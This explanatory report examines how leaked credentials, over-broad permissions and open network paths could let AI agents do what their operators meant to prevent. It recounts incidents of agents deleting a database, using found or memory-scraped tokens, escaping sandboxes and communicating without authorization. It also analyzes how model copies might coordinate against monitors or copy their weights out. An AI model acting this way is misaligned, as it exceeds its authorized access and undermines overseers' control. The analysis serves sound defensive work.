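# Whether ordinary security failures in AI agents could become channels for misaligned behavior

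## What makes a security failure a channel for misaligned behavior?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company database, to take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. People use agents to write software, browse the web and handle routine office work. This work requires access to real systems, and organizations often manage that access badly, leaving passwords in forgotten files and granting far broader permissions than the job needs.

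A security weakness becomes a *channel* when an agent can use it to do something its operators meant to prevent. Security specialists worried about such weaknesses long before agents existed, because thieves exploit them and careless employees cause accidents through them. But training can also leave a model with aims its operators did not intend, and a weakness that lets in a thief might be just as useful to an agent acting on those aims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a string of weaknesses to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

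### How an agent gets power over real systems

A language model by itself only produces text. It can act only through the software around it, called the scaffolding or harness, which finds the requests for action in the model's output and executes them. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

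*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent repeats. A user states a task. The model reads it along with retrieved documents, stored memory and tool descriptions, then proposes actions. The scaffolding may check the proposals against some rules. The tools then act on files, networks or cloud services, and the results go back to the model for the next step. So nobody, including the developer, can list in advance every file the agent will open. The paper compares 16 such systems, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and a Huawei phone agent. All 16 run with privileges on the user's machine, in the cloud or both.

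What the tools can do depends heavily on credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. The *scope* of a credential or tool is the set of actions and data it permits. A database typically accepts a valid key from whoever presents it, whether that is the administrator who created the key or a program that found it in a file. Many credentials also give *standing access*, which stays valid even when no task is under way.

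Outbound access means the network connections an agent can make to systems outside its own environment. Without it, an agent can copy data but cannot send it out. A scheduled job is a program that the system starts at set times (on Unix-like systems, a cron job), and it keeps running even if the person who set it up forgets about it. An agent can run as a scheduled job, and an agent with the right permission can create one. Much of the work people want from agents is recurring, which makes it awkward to limit how long agents hold permissions. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, suggests granting each permission only for the task at hand and revoking it straight afterwards, but notes that this fits badly with jobs like a daily calendar update.

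Operators can also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. An agent's *reach* is everything it can get to, directly or through what it finds on the way. Indirect reach is easy to underestimate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the difficulty with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get at file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of people with access, can change who may change that list, and so on. An agent may also gain further access from the contents of files. For example, a readable configuration file may hold the key to a database, which may hold a key to something else.

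### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list, but only for the flights that agent handles. The airline withholds the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. These limits don't presume that the clerk is dishonest, and the main benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for the rule is that it limits the damage from accidents and errors.

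A *confused deputy* is a program that holds authority from more than one source and applies the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write in its own system directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It did so using the permission it had been given for its statistics, which it could not separate from the user's permission.

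A stricter application of least privilege would have protected the bills but not solved the problem. If the staff had limited the compiler's permission to the statistics file, a user could still have named that file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy's remedy was to bind each permission to its purpose, so that the compiler uses one token to write statistics and another, supplied by the user, to write the user's output. The problem is worse with agents, because an agent holds its operator's credentials while it reads text written by strangers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers benefit when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

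### Three causes of harm

An agent can do harm by honest error, through subversion or out of misalignment.

Honest error is harm done by an agent that was trying to do what its user wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for addressing severe risks from advanced AI, gives the example of an assistant that hasn't been told its user is at a funeral and makes a joke about death that would normally be funny.

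An agent is subverted when an outsider redirects its actions. In one version, which NIST's technical staff call agent hijacking, an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent may take in. An outsider can also interfere earlier by poisoning the model's training data.

A misaligned agent knowingly acts against what its operators intend, without an outsider directing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines "knowingly" broadly. Under its definition, a system knows if it could in principle predict the reason for the harm, even if it cannot state that reason and researchers would have to extract it from the model's internal activity. A lending model biased against a minority would therefore be misaligned. A narrower definition is more useful for questions about stray access keys. Under that one, an agent acts knowingly only if it has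 worked out that its operators would object and goes ahead anyway.

Other papers classify these failures differently, so published claims about "misaligned" agents are hard to compare. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, calls an action aligned only if it serves the user's instruction, can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, and has no unauthorized or undesired consequences. Both a hijacked agent and one that accesses the wrong database by mistake fail that test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) instead groups misread goals, bad configuration, planted text and alignment failures under "unintentional harm", because the operator meant well.

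*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Unless someone specifies the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that no test could refute. The paper points to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what people could have known at the time. That seems right, and it matters a good deal for agents because the public often learns only about the outcome.

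### Reward hacking and lasting hidden aims

Even in the narrow sense, misalignment covers two things that call for very different levels of alarm. One is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a set of tests pass might edit the tests. The agent may know that nobody wanted this, but its goal is the score, and it has nothing further to pursue once it gets it.

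A lasting hidden aim continues after the task ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly distinguishes short-horizon goals, which are easier to identify and address, from long-horizon goals, which could lead to severe harms. In one of its long-horizon scenarios, an AI system that helps to plan a city settles on a single layout for every neighborhood. The system fabricates polls to show popular support and hides records of complaints because it believes people would agree if they knew better. Concealment makes such an aim hard to catch. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) reserve the word "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so they count an agent that openly ignores an instruction as misaligned but not as scheming.

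The same flawed reward could plausibly produce either reward hacking or deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well under supervision for the sake of some other goal. This makes the two harder to separate in training than in theory. In another of Google DeepMind's scenarios, developers reward a coding system each time one of its changes goes into use, and the system acquires the goal of getting changes into use instead of writing good code. Badly chosen rewards like this one are a common cause of reward hacking, but Google DeepMind lists the case under long-horizon goals, as an example of deceptive alignment.

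### One stray key, four explanations

An agent on a maintenance task might open a configuration file, find a database key that somebody left there, use the key to log in, and copy or delete the database.

A similar failure occurred on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that a coding agent running Anthropic's model hit a credential mismatch during routine work in the staging environment, where developers test changes apart from the live system. The agent searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the token was broadly scoped, and the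 hosting company, Railway, helped recover the data.

In the PocketOS case, the agent seems to have been trying to clear an obstacle to its assigned work, so the natural reading is honest error. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think misinterpreted instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may also explain other database deletions better than any covert plan. Still, by itself, the sequence of file read, login and deletion is consistent with four different explanations.

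| Cause | Why the agent used the key | How long the purpose lasts | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | It took the live database for a test copy | Until someone corrects the mistake | Carries on with the task, or reports the damage |
| Subversion | Planted text told it to | As long as the outsider's text stays in its input or memory | Sends the data to the outsider |
| Reward hacking | The database held the answers, or stood in the way of a passing score | Until the scoring ends | Submits the result |
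| Lasting hidden aim | The data or the access serves a goal beyond the task | Across tasks and sessions | Keeps the key and leaves it out of the report |

Because the key is valid, the database's log may contain the same lines in every row. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that encounters hostile instructions in a bug report, then reads a cloud credentials file and sends the contents away. The logs show only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations". Outsiders have even less evidence to work with. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that when someone else's agent causes damage, the victim sees the loss or the odd traffic but cannot tell from local evidence which operator or session produced it.

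To tell the rows apart, investigators need the rest of the session, including what the agent had read, what it did next, and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Researchers already grade agents this way. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has the evaluator read the agent's reasoning and decide whether the harm was an intended goal or a mistake made while pursuing a harmless one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a starker test, in which an AI can enter an override code that stops a rescue. The grader marks the act as harmful if the AI understood what the code does and entered it anyway, but not if it thought the code would confirm the emergency dispatch, although the person dies in both cases. Both methods reduce the uncertainty but don't eliminate it, because they rely on the model's written reasoning, which may differ from the process that produced the action.

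### What a weakness adds

The key in the configuration file is identical in all four rows. It gives an agent an option without a motive, so finding a thousand such keys would not show how many agents are misaligned. The key does change how much damage follows once a motive exists. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about hijacking, where a planted instruction that does little inside a tight sandbox could cause a data theft if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a similar point about scheming, saying that its severity depends on both the model's propensity to scheme and the resources that people entrust to it.

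The opportunities a model has during training may influence its motives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a hypothetical trading system that receives a reward for profits and a penalty only when someone catches it insider trading, so it learns to track whether it will be caught. By the same logic, a training environment with many working access keys left exposed could teach a model to look for them.

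The effect of a security weakness on an agent already in use is the difference between what the agent could do with the weakness in place and what it could do with the weakness repaired, assuming the same aims and abilities. This difference is close to zero if the agent's official permissions already cover the harmful act. It is also small if the agent can readily break in another way, such as by finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it. An exposed access key should therefore matter most to an agent that has modest access of its own and no reliable way to break in without the key.

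## What would a misaligned agent need from the systems around it?

How useful a stray access key would be to a misaligned agent depends on what the agent would do with it. Sabotaging a research project may require only permission to work on it, while running a copy of the model on somebody else's computers requires the model's files, a way to send them out, and machines to run them on. Developers' risk reports and safety frameworks describe the outcomes they fear in enough detail to work out what access each one needs.

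### The outcomes developers fear

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes six ways the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could cause serious harm. The model could undermine AI safety research by doing slightly poor work most of the time, or by tampering with a few important experiments. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or plant training data that gives later models bad aims. It could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server and run there. Or it could start an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covers sabotage inside other AI developers and major governments. The April update leaves those out because few outsiders were using Mythos Preview.

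OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets laws on advanced AI. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework is about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, so a model that stole a few hundred dollars would match the conduct described but fall far below the threshold.

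Access alone doesn't cause any of these outcomes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows an idea from criminology, that harm requires a motive, the ability to carry it out, and absent or ineffective control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set motives and skills aside because researchers understand them too poorly. They focus on where people deploy a system, its permissions, and its "affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world. Ordinary security weaknesses usually give a system affordances that nobody meant it to have.

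Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough access to cause a loss of control if they are misaligned or malfunction. An inventory of official permissions would miss the access that a system could get by itself, for example through stray keys or open networks.

| Feared outcome | Access it needs | What an ordinary weakness could supply | What may still stand in the way |
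|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies inside the developer | Chips to run the model, or privileged access to a copy that is already running | A key to the model, or permission to start jobs | Usage records and later security checks |
| Hidden copies outside | The weights, outbound access, a server, and money or stolen computing power | The outbound access, or a key to someone's cloud account | Getting the weights, then running unaided |
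| Theft of weights | Permission to read the weights and a route out for very large files | An over-broad storage permission or an open network path | A second person's approval, and limits on transfer speed |
| Sabotage of work | Permission to change code, data or experiments | Access to work outside the task, or a route around review | Often nothing, because the job provides the access |
| Seizure of computing power or money | A cloud account, job-creation rights or payment credentials | Any of these | Spending limits and fraud checks |
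| Harm to third parties | Outbound access and a way into the victim's systems | Both | The victim's own defenses |

A hidden copy inside the developer's own systems is probably the way for a model to run without human knowledge that requires the least access. Anthropic notes that such a copy could be a complete instance with its own chips, or just a program with specially privileged access to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Such a program would not need to move the weights. An ordinary security flaw has already given people part of this access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for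 about two of them it included Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had to learn about it from an outside tip.

Stealing the weights is much harder. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and makes privileged users log in again every hour. The weights are several terabytes in size, and transferring just two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A forgotten key wouldn't raise the speed limit and shouldn't bypass the second employee's approval.

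Some of these controls are designed to stop a thief who is outside, though. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential is useless on the thief's own machines. An agent running inside an approved location would pass that check. Anthropic also says its protections for model weights don't cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It rates the controls as only a weak safeguard against a model copying itself out. It is more reassured by its belief that Mythos Preview wouldn't try this and couldn't do much harm outside if it succeeded. How much harm a model could do depends on its abilities, so that reassurance may not apply to a more capable model.

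An agent depends least on security weaknesses when it commits sabotage, because it often has the access already. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the company's pathways, and that limited access alone cannot rule out any of them. A weakness could still let an agent change work that nobody assigned to it, or alter training data after the automatic filters have run. But access controls can't stop an agent from doing its assigned work badly.

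One cloud key may meet an agent's need for both computing power and money, since the key's owner gets the bill. There is little public evidence about agents seeking money. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, asks how one of the company's models "attempted to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding". The question assumes there was an attempt but gives no details.

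To harm a third party, an agent needs a weakness in its operator's security that lets it reach outside systems and one in the victim's that lets it in. An operator that manages its credentials well can therefore still be the source of a breach if it doesn't restrict the agent's network access.

An agent might do some of these things without any lasting hidden goal. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview copied itself to an outside system, it would most likely do so as an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a long task. A hidden internal copy could similarly help an agent get past a permission barrier or a request limit.

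### Reach as a graph

The table lists each kind of access separately, but one kind of access can lead to another. A graph can represent this. Each node is a system, and an edge, drawn as an arrow from system A to system B, means that an agent with access to A can get to B through a credential, a permission or a network path. Often the agent needs more than one of these. For example, a database key is useless without a network connection to the database, so that edge exists only if the agent has both. The agent's reach is every system it can get to by following edges from its starting point.

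Suppose an agent is allowed to use two systems: a code repository and a package cache, which stores copies of software that programs depend on. Somebody has left a key to a cloud account in the repository. The account's role, or set of permissions, allows it to read the backups and create scheduled jobs. An agent that uses the key can reach five systems instead of two, because it gains access to the cloud account, the backups and the job scheduler.

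| Situation | Systems the agent can reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing repaired | Repository, package cache, cloud account, backups, job scheduler | 5 |
| Key removed from the repository | Repository, package cache | 2 |
| Role narrowed to exclude backups and jobs | Repository, package cache, cloud account | 3 |
| Key removed, but a second copy sits in the package cache | All five | 5 |
| Role narrowed, with a second copy in the package cache | Repository, package cache, cloud account | 3 |

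Removing the key is the better repair only if there is no other way into the cloud account. If the package cache holds a second copy, deleting the first achieves nothing, while narrowing the role still reduces reach to three. Revoking the key, so that the cloud provider stops accepting it, would disable every copy at once, but not a different key to the same account. In practice, checking what a role permits is easier than making sure that no other key survives in some old file.

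The search can continue past five. If the backups contain a password, whatever that password opens becomes another node, and the calculation continues until a round adds nothing new. Some evidence suggests that agents look for such edges. NDTV, quoting Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal trials. Permission to change access rights is especially dangerous because an agent that has it can add its own edges, much like O'Hara in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. Anthropic says Mythos Preview does not have that permission.

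The number of nodes is a crude measure of danger. The job scheduler may matter more than the other four systems combined if it lets an agent keep acting after its session ends, and the package cache matters a good deal if other machines install software from it. Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider every action an affordance could enable and the bad consequences, not just the action they intended. For a graph, this means labeling each node with the worst thing an agent could do there.

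The graph also helps explain changes OpenAI made after the breach of Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it designed new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. On the graph, this means that no single edge should lead out. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, which are nodes that connect otherwise separate workloads.

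Requiring two failures helps most when they have different causes. Suppose each of two barriers is faulty in one environment out of 100. If the faults are independent, both occur together in one environment out of 10,000. If the same misconfigured file causes both faults, they occur together in one environment out of 100.

### The effect of numbers

A graph shows where an agent could go, but the agent still has to find a route. Suppose a single agent has a 0.001 probability of finding a given weakness. A test with 50 independent runs would then have about a 5% chance of revealing it, so the operator might reasonably conclude that agents don't find it.

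Now suppose that 1,200 agents search independently, roughly the number that took part in unauthorized communication at OpenAI in July 2026. The chance that none of them finds the weakness is 0.999^1200, or about 30%. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70,

or about 70%. No agent has become any cleverer or worse behaved.

Copies of the same model don't search independently, however, because they have the same training and tend to have similar ideas. In the extreme case where all 1,200 do exactly the same thing, their chance of finding the weakness falls back to that of one agent, 0.1%. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weakness is of a kind this model tends to look for. If it is, each copy finds it with probability 0.01, and if it isn't, no copy finds it. Each copy's overall chance is still 0.001, but the chance that at least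 one succeeds drops from 70% to about 10%. When any copy does find the weakness, about 12 copies find it.

Copies of a model tend to search in similar ways, so defenders can use a test copy to find flaws that the other copies would likely find. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own sandboxes and expects this to make escape harder. The benefit depends on the model reporting what it finds, and would be lost if the model deliberately held back during the tests.

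Sharing what they find raises the chance that a group of agents can carry out a harmful act, whereas similarity between them lowers it. Suppose the act requires three separate weaknesses, and each agent finds each one independently with probability 0.001. The chance that a particular agent finds all three is one in a billion. Among 1,200 agents that don't share, the chance that any of them finds all three is about one in a million. If they share everything, each weakness needs to be found by only one agent, which has about a 70% chance of happening. The chance that the group finds all three is then 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 34%. A channel between agents may therefore be more useful to them than any single weakness they discuss on it.

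Anthropic argued in April that complicated plans would have trouble spreading among copies of Mythos Preview. The copies could communicate mostly through text that automated monitors or employees see, such as code and internal messages. If a plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. The company acknowledged that models might discover unmonitored channels, but considered the remaining risk low. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate without permission, so other developers have reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

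Having many opportunities can also work against an attacker. In a footnote, Anthropic considers a model that has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. If the model wants to attack exactly once, to limit the risk of getting caught, its best choice is *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, its chance of attacking exactly once is (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which falls toward 37% as *n* grows. The rest of the time, up to 63%, it attacks either never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give monitors more chances to catch it. (The printed formula in the footnote lacks a "1 −", but the percentages are right.) The argument fails if copies of the model can coordinate, since they could then agree on a single attempt.

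### Would a capable agent need anyone's carelessness?

An agent that can discover zero-day vulnerabilities may not need a forgotten password. If the models of concern are good enough at hacking, cleaning up credentials might distract from the real problem, which is the models' goals.

Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support to both sides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in a third-party environment, so the models did not have to hack their way out. The same post cites OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and concluded that the sandbox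 itself needed hardening too.

OpenAI's case shows that a capable agent can get out of a sandbox even when nobody has left it an easy way out. Removing a weakness can still make an agent spend more time and effort and run a greater risk of detection, even if another route exists. Suppose an agent can reach the backups in two steps with a stray key, but needs ten without it. If each step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 10% with the key and about 40% without it. The real gap may be wider, because logging in with a valid key looks more like normal work than breaking in does.

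*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes the company's similar argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. But the post points out that the defense also depends on several things going right. For threats that Anthropic could reverse, the defense works only if the model makes several attempts, enough of them happen where Anthropic is monitoring, a monitor catches at least one, and the response succeeds.

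Response time is a weak point in that chain. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. That may be fast enough to stop the theft of several terabytes over a slow connection, but it would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

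Time and effort also limit agents much less than they limit people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers people who misuse its models, argues that AI adds risk less through new exploits than by letting attackers carry out the whole sequence of an attack faster, across more targets and with fewer resources. If the same is true of agents acting without a human attacker, they would get more out of ordinary weaknesses than a human intruder does, because they can check thousands of files with little effort. Making the search longer would also do little to deter them. The risk of being caught seems a more lasting deterrent, but it depends on someone monitoring the agents.

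Removing one weakness also does little if several others serve the same purpose. Suppose five different keys open the cloud account in the earlier example, and each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.001 chance of finding any given key. The chance that at least one agent finds at least one key is about 99.8%. Revoking one key lowers that chance to 99.2%, and revoking four lowers it to 70%. Closing the route requires revoking all five.

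Such repairs can be expensive and slow. OpenAI says securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some training for two weeks while it hardened those environments and extended its monitoring. An organization that revokes keys one at a time could therefore spend a lot of time and money before its risk changes noticeably. In the example, it would do better to narrow the role's permissions first, because that protects the backups and the job scheduler whichever of the five keys an agent finds.

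## What can an agent do with a credential it was not meant to use?

A forgotten key is useful to an agent mainly because most services accept a valid key from anyone who presents it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for safer agent logins, calls such keys "bearer secrets". An agent that finds one can read the owner's private data, change their code or run up their bills. If the key belongs to an administrator, the agent may also be able to create more keys. The service will normally record all of this as the owner's activity.

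### How keys end up in files that agents read

Programs need keys to reach databases, payment services and other programs, and the quickest way to supply one is to write it into the code or a configuration file. Developers then save the code to a shared repository, often on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. If they delete the key later, it remains in the repository's history, which keeps the earlier versions.

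Setting up an agent creates more places for keys to leak. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server passes the agent's requests to a service such as a calendar or database, and it usually needs a credential for that service. Since March 2025 the standard has supported OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access through a short-lived token instead of a password. But according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, not every service supports OAuth, so many MCP tools require a long-term key instead. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual count of leaked keys by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, cites popular setup guides that tell users to put the key directly in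 a configuration file. Users who then publish that file with the rest of their code also publish the key.

Convenience features can also expose credentials. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported a leak involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer approves a command and tells the agent not to ask again, Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file, along with any password in the command. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories. Other reports differ on the details. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the settings file and another 1,160 elsewhere, including repository histories and saved agent transcripts. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes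 Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file.

Keys also turn up outside code. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organizations in 2025, the key appeared only in tools such as Slack, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of those leaks as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. A log that records every command will also record any passwords those commands contain, and anyone who compiles a public dataset from such material may unknowingly publish working keys.

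The best evidence of what an agent would find on a developer's machine comes from a criminal attack. Malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from 6,943 personal computers and build servers. GitGuardian analyzed the stolen data and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who deletes a key from one file has probably left several copies behind. These machines had all installed a malicious package, so they may not be typical.

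People rarely notice copies of credentials in configuration files, build logs and old chat transcripts because they have no reason to open most of these files. An agent looking for the cause of an error might read them within a few minutes.

### How many keys are exposed?

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, or saved changes, during 2025. Its software looks for known key formats and uses machine learning to recognize passwords and other strings that have no fixed format. The total was 34% higher than in 2024, but leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6% because the number of public commits grew by 42.7%, to 1.94 billion.

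For much of that year, code written with coding agents leaked secrets more often than code written by people alone. Commits that developers made with Claude Code leaked a secret 3.2% of the time, against an average of 1.5% for all commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human-only commits. Part of the earlier gap may be due to length, because the Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year.

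Not all of the 28.65 million secrets are working keys. Some had probably expired, and others belong to services that GitGuardian has no test for. But over 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

GitGuardian is also the original source of a figure that other papers on agents often repeat. It found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. The count of working secrets is best read as a minimum, because the rest include keys that could not be tested as well as invalid ones.

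An agent inside a company would probably find secrets in more repositories than the public data suggests. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored but only 5.6% of the public ones. People seem to be less careful when they think outsiders can't see their code.

Statistics about MCP servers themselves are less reliable. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 servers, of which 53% rely on static keys, meaning long-lived keys that rarely change, and 8.5% use OAuth. The numbers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub and had a language model judge from each README file whether it described a real server and what credentials the server used. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages seem to describe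 roughly 3,600 servers.

The language model also labeled the credential type "unknown" for 26.4% of servers. About 86% of the servers with an identified type used static keys. But the team didn't observe anyone running the servers, and a README may describe only the simplest way to set one up. Astrix, like GitGuardian, sells products for managing credentials. The study is decent evidence that setup instructions usually call for static keys, but weaker evidence about what companies do.

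### Scope, lifetime and binding

A narrow scope limits what an agent can do with a credential. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which somebody planted instructions in a public GitHub repository. An agent read them, copied material out of its user's private repositories and published it. The agent could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. With a token for the public repository alone, it would still have read the instructions but could not have copied anything from the private ones.

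A short lifetime makes a token less likely to still work when an agent finds it. Suppose a token that lasts one hour ends up in a file, and an agent reads the file at a random moment during the following year. The chance that the token still works is 1 in 8,760, or about 0.01%. A token with no expiry date would work all year. But an hour is plenty of time for an agent that uses a token immediately. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

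Binding ties a credential to one machine or one agent, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. In Ganesan's design, a secure chip holds a private key and the service holds the matching public key. At login, the service sends the agent's machine a fresh challenge, the chip signs it, and the service checks the signature against the public key. The service then issues a short-lived token and ties that to the agent's key too, using an existing standard called DPoP. The private key never leaves the chip, so the model can't read it or paste it anywhere.

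Each signature also includes a counter that has to increase with every use. If somebody cloned the key when the counter was at 41, both the original and the clone would sign their next request with 42. The service would detect the repeated number and revoke the credential, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of this system. Like Anthropic's check on network locations, binding doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential on the machine where it belongs. Ganesan's signing program tries to prevent this by refusing requests from programs it did not launch and requiring a person to approve the riskiest actions. A hijacked agent could still do anything else its own permission covers.

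| What the agent does | Narrow scope | Short lifetime | Binding to one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an old copy of a credential in a file | Limits the damage | The credential has probably expired | Useless on any other machine |
| Sends the credential to an outsider | Limits the damage | The outsider has until it expires | Useless to the outsider |
| Uses it at once, on the machine where it belongs | Limits the damage | Little help | Little help, unless the machine checks which program is asking |

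### Cases in which models used keys they found

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and its behavior in tests. Several cards from 2026 include cases of agents using credentials that nobody had given them.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, describes two cases inside the company. In one, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it, though it knew the token belonged to somebody else. In the other case, the model had no tool for searching the company's internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it found on the computer it was running on to question a chatbot in a public channel, posting from its user's account. The second case is less clear-cut because the user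 had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

Anthropic then had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. The check found occasional further cases, but nothing worse. The card gives no rate for them.

Formal tests had been more reassuring. Anthropic gave models computer tasks that were impossible to complete properly and left an obviously unwanted shortcut available, such as credentials that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to use the shortcut. Yet in the same tests it often found other unapproved workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them. A model's response to a conspicuous, planted shortcut may therefore be a poor predictor of what it does with a token it comes across during real work.

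Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials for messaging services, code repositories and Anthropic's own API, all of which Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Tidying up configuration files would not have prevented this, because running programs need to keep their keys in memory. Isolating those programs from the agent, or binding the keys, would have addressed the problem more directly.

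The model sometimes tried to get around obstacles after the software had explicitly warned it not to, which fits the narrow definition of misalignment. But Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Nearly all of the serious incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. The company admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it started using them, partly because its automated tests imitate long sessions on networked computers poorly.

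According to Forkast, a news site, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a similar episode, in which the model found stored credentials and used them without the user's authorization.

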